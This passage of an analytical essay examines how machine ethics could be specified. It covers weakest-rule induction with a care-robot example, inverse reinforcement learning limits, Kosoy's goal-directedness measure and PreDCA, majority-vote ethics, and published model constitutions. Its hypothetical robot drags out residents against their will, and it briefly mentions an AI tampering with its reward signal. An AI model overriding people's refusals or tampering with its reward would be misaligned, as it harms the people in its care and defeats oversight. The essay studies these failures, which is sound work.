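| No consent, danger | None | Leave | Lift or leave |
| **Pairs admitted** | | **4 of 8** | **6 of 8** |

Both rules reproduce the examples. The permissive one allows more pairs, so it is weaker and the robot adopts it. In a fire, the robot could then leave behind a resident who is asking to be carried out. The rule is only one part of the robot's goal, so what the robot did would depend on the other parts. A robot with orders to clear the corridor might drag out a resident who had refused, and its ethical rule would allow this.

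Bennett's proof would favour the permissive rule here. It counts the possible sets of further correct decisions that a rule admits. Of the four pairs that involve danger, the consent rule admits two, which gives $2^2 = 4$ sets, and the permissive rule admits all four, which gives $2^4 = 16$. This count rises when a rule leaves correct responses open but does not fall when it leaves wrong ones open. Bennett's definition of success is stricter, since a rule has to admit exactly the correct decisions. If all 16 sets are equally likely to be the correct one, each rule has a 1 in 16 chance of matching it. By that definition, a robot that knows nothing about danger has no reason to prefer the permissive rule.

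Designers could restrict the language in which the robot states its rules. Bennett describes a DeepMind program, the Apperception Engine, that generalised well partly because its language allowed only very general rules and suited the sequences it had to explain. If the robot's language had no word for danger, the robot couldn't state the permissive rule and would choose the consent rule instead. But it also couldn't state a reasonable exception, such as carrying an unconscious resident out of a fire.

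A different restriction would keep the word "danger" but require every rule to pick one response for each situation. Four rules would then fit the examples. Each would admit four pairs, so they would be equally weak and the robot could not choose among them.

The choice of language matters here much as the choice of reference machine does in universal intelligence. A robot that chose the shortest rule would probably pick the consent rule, since an exception takes extra words, but a language with one short word for the permissive rule would reverse this. Weakness depends on how many cases the language distinguishes, though not on how a rule is worded. If the robot's language had words for ten kinds of danger, the permissive rule would admit 42 pairs and the consent rule 22. The choice of language can also have worse effects than a change of reference machine, because a small vocabulary may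 be unable to express the right rule.

Bennett and Maruyama require the examples to be "sufficiently representative" but leave others to define what that means. In this case, two more examples would settle everything, but the robot would then have an example for every situation and nothing left to infer. A real robot might have to consider 20 yes-or-no features, which give more than a million situations. To choose a few hundred that represent the rest, people would need to know which features matter morally, which is much of what the robot was supposed to learn.

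Poor examples can also mislead the robot about which feature matters. Bennett and Maruyama claim that the weakest rule would eliminate bias from mere correlations. But if every consenting resident in the examples lived on the ground floor and every other resident lived upstairs, the rule "lift exactly when the resident is on the ground floor" would fit the examples as well as the consent rule does and be exactly as weak.

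It seems better to have the robot look for disagreement among the rules that fit. Here they disagree only about danger, so the robot would ask about danger before it had to act. With many features there would be too many questions, so people should first answer those where a mistake could do the most harm. The robot would also need a default action, such as calling a nurse, to take while it waits for an answer.

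### What behaviour leaves open

People can't label every case, but a machine can also learn by observing how they act. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a limit on what this method can achieve when the person makes mistakes.

They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those wants into a policy $\pi$:

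$$p(R) = \pi$$

The planner includes the person's reasoning, biases and lapses of memory. A machine can observe only the policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function, so behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function, even if the machine can predict everything the person will ever do. Whatever the machine does on the person's behalf will therefore be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake, according to some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

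Machine learning researchers usually escape such results by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here, because three absurd explanations are among the simplest. For the resident who keeps going to the locked door, they would be:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward function is.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she succeeds perfectly.
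- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and she fails every time.

A few lines of code can build each of these explanations from a description of her behaviour. Every explanation has to contain enough information to produce that behaviour, so none can be much shorter than that description. Simplicity also cannot distinguish a sensible explanation from one that reverses both the reward function and the planner. The two produce the same behaviour and are nearly the same length, but a machine that accepted the reversed version would work against everything she wanted.

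Armstrong and Mindermann argue but do not prove that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe how each bias works. In one experiment they cite, how much people were willing to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what the buyers wanted would have to separate this effect from their taste for chocolate.

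The theorem also assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single digit, but they would have to know the explanation already. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must add *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People must share assumptions like these, since they often agree about one another's motives.

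Value learning may still work despite the theorem. Treating "please lift me" as evidence that someone wants to be lifted is a normative assumption, and a very good one. But the assumption comes from the designers, so they should list it in the specification with the other ethical choices and state when it fails, for example when the speaker is delirious.

### Finding whose goals to serve

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure of *goal-directed intelligence* that excludes the absurd explanations. A policy scores highly if some simple goal exists that no simple policy could pursue as well. In symbols,

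$$g(\pi) = \max_{\zeta,\, U} \left[ \min_{\pi'} K(\pi') - K(U) - D(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) \right]$$

Here $U$ is a utility function and $\zeta$ is a set of beliefs about the environment. The minimum is over all policies $\pi'$ that do at least as well as $\pi$ under $U$ and $\zeta$. $D(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta)$ measures how far $\zeta$ departs from a standard prior $\zeta_0$.

Suppose it takes 200 bits to describe a gardener's goal and 100 bits to describe her special beliefs, while the simplest policy that would do as well takes 1,000 bits. Her score is at least 700. If her goal were instead to do exactly what she does, the score would be close to zero, because describing that goal would take about as many bits as describing her policy. Explanations in which she wants nothing, or wants the opposite of what she achieves, also fail, because a trivial policy would do at least as well as hers.

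*Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* points out that Kosoy's measure includes agents that effectively pursue something other than reward, while universal intelligence misses them. Scores on her measure also depend far less on the reference machine than universal intelligence scores do, because changing the machine alters them by no more than a fixed number of bits.

The measure excludes the absurd explanations by assuming that an agent is good at getting what it wants. This is also a normative assumption, and it fits some people poorly. A compulsive gambler may be highly skilled at finding money to bet with but very bad at stopping, even though he wants most of all to stop. A machine that looked for the goal he pursued most skilfully would help him gamble.

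Kosoy uses the measure mainly in a proposed design that she first called PreDCA, for "Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance", and renamed Physicalist Superimitation in *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*. The machine searches its model of the world for *precursors*, which are roughly the agents its existence depended on. It selects its user from these, works out the user's utility function and chooses the policy that serves that function best. Tampering with a reward signal would not help the machine, because that would not change who its precursors were.

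This design selects people by their part in creating the machine, which isn't obviously the right moral test. The engineers who built a care robot would be precursors, but the residents it lifts might not be. Anyone who used the design in a specification would have to justify leaving the residents out, or rely on the engineers to care about them.

Readers of the 2023 overview also found technical problems. One pointed out that a short program can pursue a goal extremely well by searching through every option, so a very effective agent could get a low score. Kosoy agreed and described the version that ignores computing time as a toy model. Another reader challenged her conjecture that a sufficiently intelligent agent has an essentially unique utility function. If a Go player's winning strategy never leads to a certain odd position, assigning that position a slightly lower utility would not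 change the strategy. Kosoy accepted that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested repairs. The care robot has the same problem, since the behavior of a nurse who has never been in a fire does not show whom she would carry out against their will.

A more practical method starts with a guess about the goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives the example of a mouse that always moves towards the cheese. The researcher guesses that the mouse is trying to get cheese, models what it would do if that were true, and measures how well the model predicts its movements. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) replies that this measure gives unintuitive results in some extreme cases and is impossible to compute in others. Even when the method works, it tests only goals that somebody has thought of, so it misses the ones a specification writer would most want to find.

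### Whether the majority's view is ethics

Bennett and Maruyama want a machine to learn what the majority of a population would consider ethical. They add that it could also learn the views of smaller groups and of individuals who differ from the norm, but they don't say whose view should prevail when those views conflict.

The obvious objection is that majorities can be wrong. If most families in a care home approved of lifting confused residents into the bath against their will, the robot would learn to do it. It would have learned the majority opinion correctly, but that opinion doesn't determine whether the residents have a right to refuse. Bennett and Maruyama say they are addressing how a machine can learn an existing standard, and they leave open how a standard gains authority. They also warn that a machine trained by a criminal organisation would learn that organisation's ethics.

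Majority judgments can also be inconsistent. Suppose three nurses consider whether a resident understood a question and whether anyone who understands may refuse. They agree that her refusal stands only if both are true.

| | Did she understand? | May anyone who understands refuse? | Does her refusal stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse B | Yes | No | No |
| Nurse C | No | Yes | No |
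| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The majority's three answers are inconsistent, even though each nurse's own answers are consistent. No rule can reproduce all three, so a robot looking for the weakest rule that does would find none. It would have to use the nurses' votes either on the reasons or on the result, and that choice determines whether it lifts the resident.

People's opinions also depend on how they are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people from different cultures explained the same behaviour differently, and others in which the order of questions changed how people reported their own values. A machine could therefore influence the majority it was supposed to learn from by choosing the order of its questions. Designers can reduce this influence by varying the order and wording, but they still have to decide which rights no majority may override.

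### How developers specify conduct now

Besides using examples and observed behaviour, companies that build language models write down what they want in ordinary prose and use it in training. Wyrick describes one such method, Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written set of principles. Further training uses feedback from an AI system to reinforce answers that follow the principles.

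Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes the Model Spec. The Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's rules override those of businesses that build on its models, and the businesses' rules override most requests from users. The Model Spec also gives examples of good and bad answers. Anthropic's constitution includes a few absolute prohibitions, but it mostly explains values and the reasons for them, so that the model can use judgement where no rule applies.

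Neither document derives its requirements from a formal definition of intelligence. They also don't need a threshold to determine which machines they cover, because each company writes for its own models. Both assume a good deal of general ability, since a chess engine, for example, could not follow an instruction to weigh a user's wishes against other people's interests.

These documents state principles and illustrate them, so in Bennett and Maruyama's terms they combine an intensional definition with an ostensive one. But while their agent would consult its rule, training only adjusts a model's weights until its answers fit the principles well enough in the cases that come up. Several policies may fit those cases equally well. The care robot's problem can therefore recur, because a model that has learned to respect refusals in ordinary conversations may not do so in an emergency. Publishing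 the documents at least lets outsiders look for such gaps by testing the model in situations that the principles cover but the examples do not.
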